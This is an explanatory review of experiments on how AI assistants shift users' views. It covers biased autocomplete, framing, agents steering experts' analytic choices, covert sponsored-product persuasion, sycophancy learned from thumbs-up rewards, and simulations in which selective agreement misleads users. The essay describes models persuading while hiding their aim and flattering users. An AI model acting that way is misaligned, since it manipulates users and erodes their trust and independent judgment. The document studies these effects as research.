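Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help. The others used an assistant that favoured one side and was built on GPT-3, a model from before ChatGPT. When a writer paused for three-quarters of a second, the assistant began to suggest a continuation in grey, letter by letter. Writers could accept it one word at a time, ask for another or carry on by themselves.

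Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people without one to write a paragraph that agreed with it. In a survey afterwards, they were also significantly more likely to say that they held the assistant's opinion, which suggests that they weren't just accepting its suggestions to finish the task sooner. The researchers didn't ask the main question straight after the writing task, so that participants would be less inclined to give the answer they thought was expected.

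Jakesch and colleagues call this latent persuasion. People tend to stay with a default option because it is convenient, and a writing assistant may similarly shift opinions by making some views easier to express than others. They stress that a model may be "opinionated by accident", in which case the effect would be influence but not persuasion in the narrower sense. The slanted posts may also influence their readers.

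The choice of social media as the subject probably helped. The researchers chose it partly because they didn't think it was controversial enough for entrenched views to interfere. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) later tested more controversial subjects in two experiments with 2,582 people. The work appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the questions included whether education should use standardised tests, whether the death penalty should be illegal and whether felons should be allowed to vote.

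Participants' views moved towards the assistant's position in both their writing and the survey afterwards. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that this happened across the political topics and among participants of all leanings. Many people already have an opinion on the death penalty, so the effect doesn't seem limited to unfamiliar subjects like the Seattle strike.

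The researchers also compared the suggestions with pre-written arguments that people just read, and the suggestions had a stronger effect. If only the information mattered, reading the arguments should have worked about as well. In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, a single written message had most of the effect of a conversation.

The researchers attribute the difference to people in effect writing the biased view themselves when they accept a suggestion. Earlier psychological research shows that expressing a view can change a person's attitude. Attention might also explain some of the difference, because a writer has to decide whether each suggestion fits the sentence, while a reader can skim a list of arguments. To separate the two explanations, researchers could have people judge the accuracy of each suggestion without using any in their own writing.

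### The same facts in a different frame

A writing assistant with a lean supplies arguments for one side, so its users also receive one-sided information. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the information constant and change only the values a chatbot appealed to. Americans answered, on a scale from 1 to 8, whether the government should spend more or less on defence, exchanged at least six messages with one of three versions of GPT-4 Turbo, and then answered again.

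All three versions gave accurate information about the budget. One framed it in favour of lower spending, for example by emphasising that the money could go to education and healthcare. Another favoured higher spending, and the third was neutral. Participants who talked to the first version preferred lower spending than those who talked to the neutral one, and participants who talked to the second preferred higher spending.

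So a lean in framing alone may be enough to change a preference. But facts and framing are not perfectly separated. If a chatbot keeps mentioning schools and hospitals, the user is more likely to think about what else the money could buy, which is a relevant consideration as well as a frame.

Of the 514 people Wise and colleagues recruited, 178 dropped out because of connection errors, too few messages or an unfinished survey. If people who disliked a chatbot's framing were more likely to give up, those who stayed would have been easier to influence, and the results would exaggerate the effect.

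However, a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot that favoured cuts came to hold their original position more strongly, as did over half of liberals who talked to the one that favoured increases. Wise and colleagues describe this as a possible backfire effect and call their experiment exploratory. They note that large replications have found such effects to be rare when people receive factual corrections. Appeals to values that someone rejects may be different, because they suggest which side the speaker is on.

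Fisher and colleagues (2025) also studied political choices, using models with a partisan bias. According to Wise and colleagues' summary, the models shifted participants' opinions on policies and how they divided a budget, even when the bias went against a participant's own party. The bias appeared mainly in framing, with one side emphasising security and the other fairness, and the models did not rely on distinct persuasion techniques.

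### Experts and decisions with two good answers

Students and shoppers might follow an assistant because they know little about the subject, whereas experts have more knowledge to check its suggestions against. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that an agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert makes the important decisions.

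In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to analyse data on whether a fictional farming cooperative's advisory programme worked and to recommend whether to extend or end it.

The analysts had to make four decisions, each with two defensible options (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). One was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating costs. Another was whether to compare the farms' results, adjusting for other differences, or to compare how much those results had changed over time. Both comparisons are common, and they can give different answers.

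For each decision and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The analysts didn't know this. The agent made the best honest case for its option. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the hidden prompt forbade the agent to falsify data and told it to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

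Across the four analytical decisions, the analysts' choices matched the agent's lean 86% of the time. A coin flip had set the lean, so someone who ignored the agent would still match it about half the time. The analysts would therefore reach the same 86% if they left 72% of the decisions to the agent and made the other 28% independently, since 72% plus half of 28% is 86%.

Some of this could be indifference, since an analyst who thinks both measures of yield are fine may as well take the one on offer. But Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, and in 6% when it agreed. So the agent often changed decisions that people had begun to make for themselves.

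### What fifty people can show

Fifty is a small sample, but the effect on the analytical decisions was very large. Even if each analyst's four decisions counted as only one observation, the margin of error on the 86% would be about 10 points either way, leaving the result far above 50%. The researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started, though ideally they would have done so before anyone started. This left slightly more room for choosing a favourable analysis, but hardly enough to produce a result of this size.

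The sample size matters much more for the final recommendation. When the agent favoured extending the programme, 54% of analysts recommended it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured the alternative. With about 25 people in each group, that 18-point difference has a margin of error of roughly 27 points. In the researchers' main analysis, which adjusts for some of participants' characteristics, the effect was 17 points with a p-value of .069. According to TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, that p-value came from a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would roughly double the p-value.

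The agent may have had less effect here because the recommendation depended more on the numbers. The cooperative had set a threshold for how effective the programme needed to be, so an analyst could compare her estimate with it. But the estimate came from the four earlier decisions. The direction of the agent's lean on those decisions was enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and it needs repeating with more people. If it holds up, an agent can affect a conclusion through a series of technical choices even when its direct advice about the conclusion has little effect.

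The 86% figure may not apply to agents in ordinary use. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports that the researchers deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences. An unmodified agent might list both options and ask which one the analyst wants. It might also pick one without mentioning the other, and then its lean would determine the choice without any argument.

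### Whether following the agent was a mistake

Both options were defensible, so no analyst made an error just by accepting the agent's choice. TecnoAndroid's article argues that accepting a convincing, methodologically sound argument doesn't in itself mean giving up intellectual independence. People take advice from colleagues in the same way. An analyst with limited time might sensibly save her effort for questions that have a wrong answer.

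Recommending something that didn't fit one's own estimate would be a clearer fault. The agent's lean may have made this more common, by 23 percentage points, but the result was not statistically significant (p = .110).

The experiment also can't show whether the analysts would have rejected bad advice, because the agent wasn't supposed to give any. Three of the 50 analysts who used the agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who worked without one. But those 11 had chosen to work alone and had less experience on average, so the agent may not explain the difference. TecnoAndroid's article also describes research by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions with AI suggestions that were deliberately wrong. Participants said "I don't know" much less often. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without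 AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. They were not experts working in their own field, but people who defer to an AI when doing so is harmless may not notice when it becomes harmful.

Deference can also mislead a whole field, even when it causes no problem for any one analyst. Suppose 100 teams are evaluating similar programmes and, without AI, would split evenly between the two measures of yield. If they all used an agent with a trained-in lean as strong as the assigned one, about 86 would choose the same measure. Readers of their reports could easily conclude that the teams had independently found that measure to be better. In the experiment, coin flips prevented this by sending different analysts in different directions, but a trained-in lean would be the same in every copy of the model.

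### Putting a product first

In the experiments described so far, the assistant argued for its side or at least framed the facts in its favour. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, included a much weaker lean that changed only the order of a list. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book from a Kindle catalogue, and participants could receive the book they chose afterwards. The researchers had marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored.

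Some participants used a search engine that put sponsored books near the top. The rest talked to one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which showed its recommendations in a row that people could swipe through. There were four versions of the chat:

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Difference from search |
|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | |
| Chat, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | +4.4 points |
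| Chat, model told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | +18.3 points |
| Chat, model told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | +33.1 points |
| Chat, model told to persuade | 61.2% | +38.8 points |

When the chatbot only put sponsored books first, people didn't choose them detectably more often than with the search engine. The margin of error is about 6 points, so the true difference could be anything from a slight fall to a rise of about 10 points. When the model was told to persuade, people chose sponsored books more than twice as often. The five models did not clearly differ within any version.

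This null result matters because the version with neutral descriptions comes closest to conversation with a lean but no aim to persuade. If people took whatever a fluent and helpful chatbot showed them, far more should have chosen the sponsored books in the chat than in the search. Most of the effect appeared only when the model was instructed to persuade.

In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, the instruction to persuade made little difference. The two results are compatible if the instruction's effect depends on whether the facts already favour one side, as they do when a conspiracy theory is false. No facts favour a book that researchers sponsored at random, so without an instruction, nothing would lead a model to praise it or readers to prefer it.

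Placement may still have had some effect. The search engine promoted sponsored books too, so the comparison is between two kinds of placement. If people had chosen at random, 20% would have picked a sponsored book. Only the share in the chat was clearly above that. The lean was also limited to the order of the books. A model that had learned from its training text to prefer certain authors might describe their books more warmly without being told to promote them, and the experiment didn't include such a model.

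Hiding the persuasion made it less effective. Compared with placement alone, a model that persuaded without concealment raised the share by 34 points, and one that concealed its aim raised it by 14. A model that has to hide its aim presumably can't use some of its strongest methods. Still, 14 points is a large effect for one shopping session. A longer experiment has tested concealed persuasion over eight weeks.

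Participants could also exchange their book for a dollar. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as evidence that the models created real interest in the books, because people who had merely gone along with a chatbot should have been more likely to take the money. But most participants in every group took the dollar, so many may not have cared much which book they chose, and this might also have made them easier to steer.

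### How often people noticed, and whether it helped

Few shoppers noticed the chatbot's bias. When the model tried to persuade them without hiding it, 22.3% said afterwards they had noticed some bias, compared with 14.6% when it concealed its aim. Those who noticed were usually right about which books the chatbot had promoted, since 80% of the books they named in the first case and 68% in the second were sponsored.

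These figures can't show whether noticing the bias protected anyone. A shopper might notice it because the chatbot was pushing her especially hard, or because she was already suspicious and would have resisted anyway. The version people noticed more often was also more effective. To find out whether awareness helps, researchers have to choose at random which participants to make aware of the bias, for example by warning them.

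In one version of the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, participants read beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and each promoted book carried the word "Sponsored". The share who chose a promoted book was 5.7 percentage points lower than without the warning and labels. The margin of error was about 7 points, so the warning and labels might have had no effect or might have lowered the share by up to about 12 points. At best, they removed about a third of the chatbot's increase over the search engine.

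Even then, many people did not identify the promoted books when asked. Each person's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias. The average score was 35.1%, compared with 17.9% with no warning or label. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants may not have connected a sponsored label with bias in the chatbot. Someone may take the label to mean that the book is advertised and still assume that the chatbot's description is impartial.

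After the experiment, the researchers revealed which books they had sponsored and let participants reconsider the dollar. In the three versions where the model had tried to persuade, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had originally kept it.

Most participants in the writing experiments were unaware of the bias in the suggestions, and Digital Watch reports that telling them about it, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift in their attitudes. The later warning's failure is less surprising, because by then people had already written the paragraph and may have come to agree with it, whereas the earlier warning gave them a chance to reject the suggestions. In the study by Fisher and colleagues, recognising a model's bias also did little to reduce its effect, and knowing more about AI helped only weakly.

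It is harder to tell how much the analysts noticed. When the researchers asked them to justify their decisions, 77% repeated the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They may not have realised how much it had influenced them, but someone asked why she measured yield per hectare will normally give a reason and may not think to say where she first heard it. A trained analyst would probably have given some of the agent's arguments anyway. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along.

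The low figure still matters to anyone who reads the analysts' reports. A manager who sees a sound argument for one measure of yield cannot tell that the agent would have argued equally well for the other if the coin had landed differently.

Warnings may fail because people learn from them that a source is biased but not what it left out. A writer who learns that the assistant is biased against the death penalty still sees the same suggestions and gets no new arguments in favor of it. The analysts would have been in a similar position even if they had known about the coin flip, because the agent's case for its option was honest. To weigh it properly, they would also have needed to hear the case for the other option.

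## Experiments with chatbots that agree with the user

A sycophantic chatbot favours whichever side the user is already on, unlike an assistant with an assigned lean, which favours the same side with every user. For example, it brings up the strikers' low wages with a student who says they were right, and the food shortages with one who says they were wrong. Over many users these tilts may cancel out, leaving the chatbot with no overall lean on the strike. Both students may still end up surer of the view they started with, even if nobody wanted either of them to hold a particular view.

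People may also find this kind of influence hard to resist. If they protect themselves mainly by checking claims against what they already believe, a claim that matches those beliefs will pass the check.

### How training rewards agreement

Tuning adjusts a model to raise a score that combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is accurate and whether users like it. People often like being agreed with, so agreeable answers tend to score a little higher on the second signal, and over many rounds the model learns to agree.

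Suppose a user asks whether she should quit her job to open a café. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, and a flattering answer scores 0.7 and 0.9. If training counts only quality, the candid answer scores higher. A fairly small weight on user approval is enough to reverse this. If approval makes up a quarter of the score, the candid answer gets 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.725, and the flattering one gets 0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.75.

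OpenAI seems to have made a change of this kind in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

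The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". In this early assessment, OpenAI didn't say how much each change contributed.

The update was sycophantic even though OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but its standard tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

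Training on thumbs-up ratings rewards a model for pleasing users, whether or not they change their minds. A user who is already certain of a view can give a thumbs-up without becoming more certain. This training therefore doesn't directly give the model an incentive to influence anyone, and any change in users' beliefs may be a side effect.

### Advice about a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how often 11 models endorse what users have done. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases.

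Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested what such endorsement does. In two of them, participants imagined being the person in one of these conflicts and read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it in eight exchanges with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The sycophantic version endorsed people about as often as commercial models do. Afterwards, participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

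| Experiment | Participants | Effect on feeling in the right | Effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Participant's own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, possibly because they knew more about what had happened and had already thought about it. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person. These messages included an apology or admission of fault 75% of the time after a disapproving reply and 50% of the time after an endorsing one.

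These figures give the difference between the effects of endorsement and disapproval, so they don't show how much each contributed. The comparison between GPT-4o's summaries and Wikipedia's has the same limit. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, and they say people often read neutral replies as mild approval. In the live chats, it is also unclear who was in the right, so a participant who became less willing to apologise was not necessarily making a mistake.

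The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider their point of view. They resemble the summary with three facts for a claim and one against, because someone who hears only about her own side has less reason to apologise. A warm, human-sounding style made no clear difference to people's judgments, so the content of the replies seems to have mattered more than their tone.

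Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted their source more and were more willing to use it again. In the first and third experiments, trust ratings were 6% to 9% higher than with disapproving replies. Some participants described sycophantic models as objective or fair. But trust doesn't fully explain the influence. Participants trusted a reply more when the researchers said it came from a person rather than an AI, but its effect on their judgments was not clearly different.

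### More extreme and more certain

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. According to *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot in these experiments made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. People also rated themselves as more intelligent and empathetic afterwards.

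Extremity and certainty are separate outcomes. A person who moves from 70 to 80 on a scale of support for gun control has become more extreme. If she stays at 70 but is now sure of it, only her certainty has increased, and a survey that measured just her position would show no change.

PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that people enjoyed the conversations because the chatbots validated them, and that the research had not yet been peer reviewed.

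### Talking aloud about feminism

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, found no link between sycophancy and opinion change. They asked 616 people in Britain whether feminism had not gone far enough (0) or had gone too far (10), then randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups spoke aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes, and a control group recorded a short statement of their views. The model had no assigned position in one of the three conversation groups. In the other two, the prompt told it to maintain, if tenable, that feminism had not gone far enough or had gone too far. None of the prompts told it to persuade anyone.

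Compared with the control group, the "not far enough" version moved opinions 0.96 points towards its position, and the "too far" version moved them 0.38 points the other way. The version with no assigned position moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough", with a margin of error of about 0.27. This is further evidence that a model can shift opinion on a contested subject without being told to take a side, and the direction of the shift suggests that the model acquired a lean in training.

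The researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judge whether each conversation was sycophantic. It found sycophancy in 98% of conversations with no assigned position and about 87% of the others. Participants in sycophantic conversations felt that the model's views were closer to their own, enjoyed the exchange more and found the model more persuasive than participants in non-sycophantic ones did. But there was no clear difference in how much the two groups' opinions changed.

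This is weak evidence that sycophancy has no effect, because only around 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, assuming the three groups were about equal in size. The estimated difference in opinion between sycophantic and other conversations was 0.05 points. The margin of error, about 0.5 points, is larger than the whole effect of talking to the model with no assigned position. The researchers also did not assign sycophancy at random, so they describe the result as an association, not a causal estimate.

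If sycophancy strengthens people's existing views, it should push the two sides apart and leave the average where it was, so an average can also miss the effect. Frantzi and colleagues checked whether the association depended on people's starting opinions and found no clear sign that it did, but they used the same 40 or so conversations.

A comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. According to the researchers' statistical model, two people who started 5 points apart would end up about 5.1 points apart in the control group, and about 4.5 points apart after talking to GPT-4o with no assigned position. Nearly all of these conversations were sycophantic, so if sycophancy pushed people apart, something else outweighed it. GPT-4o's own lean could explain this, since people who disagreed with its usual position moved further towards it.

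### Whether the findings conflict

The experiments mostly measured different things. Cheng and colleagues asked people to judge their own behaviour, Rathje and colleagues measured how extreme and certain people's attitudes were, and Frantzi and colleagues asked people for their position on a public question. Someone could become more certain of her opinion about feminism without changing her position on Frantzi and colleagues' scale. All three found that people liked sycophantic conversations more.

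The word "sycophantic" also meant different things in different experiments. In the advice experiments, it meant endorsing what the person had done. In the feminism experiment, a conversation in which the model disagreed with the user could still count as sycophantic if the model softened its disagreement so much that the user's position went unchallenged. A model can say "that's a really thoughtful point" and then give a statistic that supports the other side. The model in this experiment introduced new evidence or examples in 73% of the conversations where it had no assigned position.

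One explanation that fits all three is that a validating manner changes how much people enjoy a conversation, while the facts and judgments in it change what they believe. This also fits the conspiracy experiments, in which a model that built less rapport reduced belief by about as much. Researchers could test this explanation by varying manner and content separately, so that some people hear warm disagreement and others hear cold agreement. They would need to measure both people's positions and how certain they are, and include a group who discussed something else.

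The two sets of experiments may still conflict on political attitudes, which became more extreme in one and slightly less extreme in the other. A chatbot told to validate people might make them more extreme, while an unmodified one that is polite but has its own political leaning might move them towards its position.

### Whether agreement can mislead a perfect reasoner

Wishful thinking could explain why people become more confident when a chatbot agrees with them. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether this could also happen to someone who reasons perfectly. They simulated a user who wonders whether vaccines are dangerous, in a world where vaccines are safe.

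In each round, the user states an opinion. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two new facts and reports one. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away. An impartial chatbot picks one at random, while a sycophantic one picks whichever supports what the user just said. In one version of the model, the sycophantic chatbot can also invent facts.

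A chatbot that never lies can still always pick whichever of two facts supports the user. Suppose she says that vaccines are dangerous, and each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to safety. Both facts point to safety 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so the chatbot can support her in the other 64% of its replies, although only 40% of the facts do. If she thinks the chatbot is impartial, each supporting reply multiplies her odds that vaccines are dangerous by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5. Three in a row raise her belief from 50% to 77%.

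As the user becomes more convinced that vaccines are dangerous, she says so more often, and so gets more support from the chatbot. Once she is more than about 71% sure, over half of its replies will support her, and her belief will tend to keep rising. Most users never get that far, because when a user is 50% sure, the replies still favour the truth on average. But with these numbers, about 15% of users would eventually become 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous, compared with less than 1% if the chatbot were impartial. A later model, in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026), also has a threshold beyond which sycophantic feedback strengthens the view a user started with.

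Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated conversations of up to 100 rounds for each level of sycophancy. The simulated users became 99% sure of a falsehood significantly more often than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic. Barring the chatbot from inventing facts reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

The result depends mainly on the assumption that the user thinks the chatbot chooses facts impartially. If she knew that it always supported her when it could, a supporting reply would multiply her odds by only 1.31, and she would treat a contradicting reply as stronger evidence than if she thought the chatbot was impartial. Over a long conversation, she would learn the truth.

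Chandra and colleagues also simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic but not how often. She was misled much less often, though at some levels of sycophancy she was still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot. When the chatbot was sycophantic most of the time, she noticed and stopped relying on it. Selectively presented true facts misled her more than invented ones, probably because the selection was harder to detect.

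The second user understands how a chatbot might behave, so when she is 99% sure of something, she should be wrong only about one time in a hundred. Averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, she can therefore become 99% sure of the falsehood in at most about 1% of conversations. This means most of the danger in the model comes from misunderstanding the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a very low rate would affect many people if a billion used chatbots. They connect their model to cases in which chatbots seem to have reinforced users' delusions, but a simulation can't show how often that happens.

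### A guessing game with an unmodified model

Batista and Griffiths make the same assumption about the user, but in their model the chatbot makes up examples that fit whatever she proposes. They prove that the average belief across many users then stays the same, while each user becomes surer of her own guess.

In one experiment, 557 people played a classic guessing game. They saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guesses "going up by two" and then sees 8, 10, 12 will feel confirmed, although those numbers fit both rules. Seeing 2, 8, 14 would show her that the guess was wrong. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. GPT-5.1 supplied the new numbers and chose them differently for different groups.

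| How the chatbot chose numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on how to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| To contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| From a list of random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A model given no instructions on how to choose had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. Participants became slightly more confident, and about 94% of those who gave a final answer were wrong. People who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often. Most still failed, but they appropriately became much less confident. In a fifth group, the researchers told the model to be enthusiastic and make people feel intelligent, and 11.8% found the rule, so praise didn't seem to do more harm than the model's ordinary behaviour.

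The comparison with random numbers was exploratory, and 16% of people in the random-number group left before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the group whose guesses the model confirmed. But the gap in how many people found the rule is large, at 24 percentage points with a margin of error of about 10. The game is abstract and has low stakes, so people may be more careful about things that matter to them.

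Nobody told the unmodified model to confirm participants' guesses or gave it a position to argue for. But it isn't certain that the model was agreeing with people. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have learned to agree from human ratings, taken the guess as a request for supporting examples, or continued the conversation in the most predictable way. After 2, 4, 6, a predictable continuation is 8, 10, 12, whatever the participant has guessed. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by giving the model unusual guesses, such as "the third number is the sum of the first two", and checking whether its numbers change to fit.

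## Experiments that follow users for weeks

Nearly all the experiments described so far measured people's views within minutes of a single conversation on a subject the researchers chose. In normal use, people choose what to talk about, and they may have forgotten a conversation by the time they vote or buy something. Both differences should make a chatbot's influence smaller than in these experiments. But people may also encounter the same slant in a chatbot's answers many times, which should make its influence larger.

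### Eight weeks of hidden arguments

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, compared hidden persuasion during everyday use with a single open attempt. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups:

- The first group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up naturally, the chatbot argued against the user's existing view without revealing that it was trying to persuade.
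- The second group used an unmodified chatbot.
- The third group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, more than ten times as much as eight weeks of hidden persuasion (0.034 SD). On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts are equivalent to 21 and 1 percentage points, respectively.

If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.09 SD. The effect of hidden persuasion could then range from slightly below zero to about 0.12 SD, and even the upper end is only a third of the effect of the open conversation. Adjusting for people's starting views would narrow this range, and dropouts would widen it.

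### How often the policy came up

Everyone in the third group was supposed to have the open conversation, but the hidden arguments reached only people who happened to raise the policy. Many people may use a chatbot every day for recipes and emails without mentioning a policy such as rent control. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of over 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information seeking and writing made up 77% of use. Economic policy could come up in any of these, but probably not often.

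Some arithmetic shows how much of the gap rare exposure could explain. Suppose a hidden argument moved each person who heard one by 0.36 SD, as much as the open conversation did. An average shift of 0.034 SD would then mean that 0.034 ÷ 0.36 = 9% of the group had heard one. If more people discussed the policy, the effect on each of them must have been smaller:

| Share of the group that discussed the policy | Average effect on those who did | Compared with the open conversation |
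|---|---|---|
| 9% | 0.36 SD | The same |
| 25% | 0.14 SD | 38% |
| 50% | 0.07 SD | 19% |
| 100% | 0.03 SD | 9% |

Rare exposure could therefore explain the whole gap if only about one participant in eleven discussed the policy, but none of it if everyone did, unless their discussions were much shorter than the open conversation.

The gap could also have other causes. The effect of a hidden argument in the second week had six weeks to fade before the experiment ended, while the open conversation came after the period of ordinary use. Concealment may also weaken persuasion. With the sponsored books, it cut the model's added effect from 34 percentage points to 14. If half of the effect had faded and concealment reduced it in the same proportion as with the books, each person who discussed the policy would have moved by 0.36 × 0.5 × 14/34 = 0.07 SD, and nearly half of the group could have discussed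 it. Both reductions are guesses based on other subjects, but they show that the policy needn't have been a rare topic.

The explanation matters if people start talking to chatbots about politics more often. If few participants brought up the policy but those few changed their views a lot, hidden persuasion would have a larger effect as such conversations became more common. More conversations would make less difference if most participants brought it up and hardly changed their views.

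### Whether survey experiments overstate the risk

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk that AI poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. A survey experiment estimates the effect of having such a conversation, but the risk also depends on how many people have one. In September 2026, Simon (2026) had similarly argued in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that turning the ability to persuade into real-world influence may be harder than the tests suggest. Tadepalli (2026) went further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that persuasion in studies does not carry over outside them. But an effect of 1 percentage point would be very hard to notice without an experiment.

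The conclusion is most convincing for subjects that people seldom bring up. The experiment covered one economic policy, but a chatbot that favoured certain products could promote them whenever someone asked what to buy. People also bring up candidates themselves when they ask chatbots how to vote.

The hidden arguments also opposed each user's existing view, whereas an ordinary chatbot often agrees. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested a model told either to strengthen or to weaken people's political views. The conversations made people less confident in their views, but there was no evidence that they could make people more confident. This is hard to reconcile with the experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made political attitudes more extreme and more certain. Perhaps being told that one is right has a different effect from hearing a deliberate case for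 one's own side.

### What an unmodified chatbot might have done

All three groups used a chatbot, so the experiment can't measure what an unmodified chatbot does to its users. Suppose eight weeks with any chatbot made people 3 points more favourable to the policy on a 100-point scale, because of a lean the model acquired in training. All three groups would rise by 3 points, so comparing them wouldn't show the rise. To detect it, researchers would need a fourth group that used no chatbot.

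*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested, in a single session, whether talking to an unmodified model changed opinions compared with having no conversation, and found no detectable effect. In the experiment on feminism, however, GPT-4o changed opinions without being assigned a position.

The eight-week result suggests a rough upper limit. If a chatbot that tries to change people's minds about a policy moves them by 0.034 SD, one that merely leans the same way should not move them much more, as long as the policy comes up equally often. However, a trained-in lean may affect many subjects, including ones people discuss with a chatbot every day. It also pushes everyone in the same direction, whereas Kalla's chatbot pushed supporters and opponents in opposite directions. With equal numbers on each side, even a large effect would have left average support unchanged.

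### How long a changed view lasts

In several experiments, researchers contacted people again weeks after a single conversation with an AI model. In each experiment, they had told the model to change people's views in a chosen direction.

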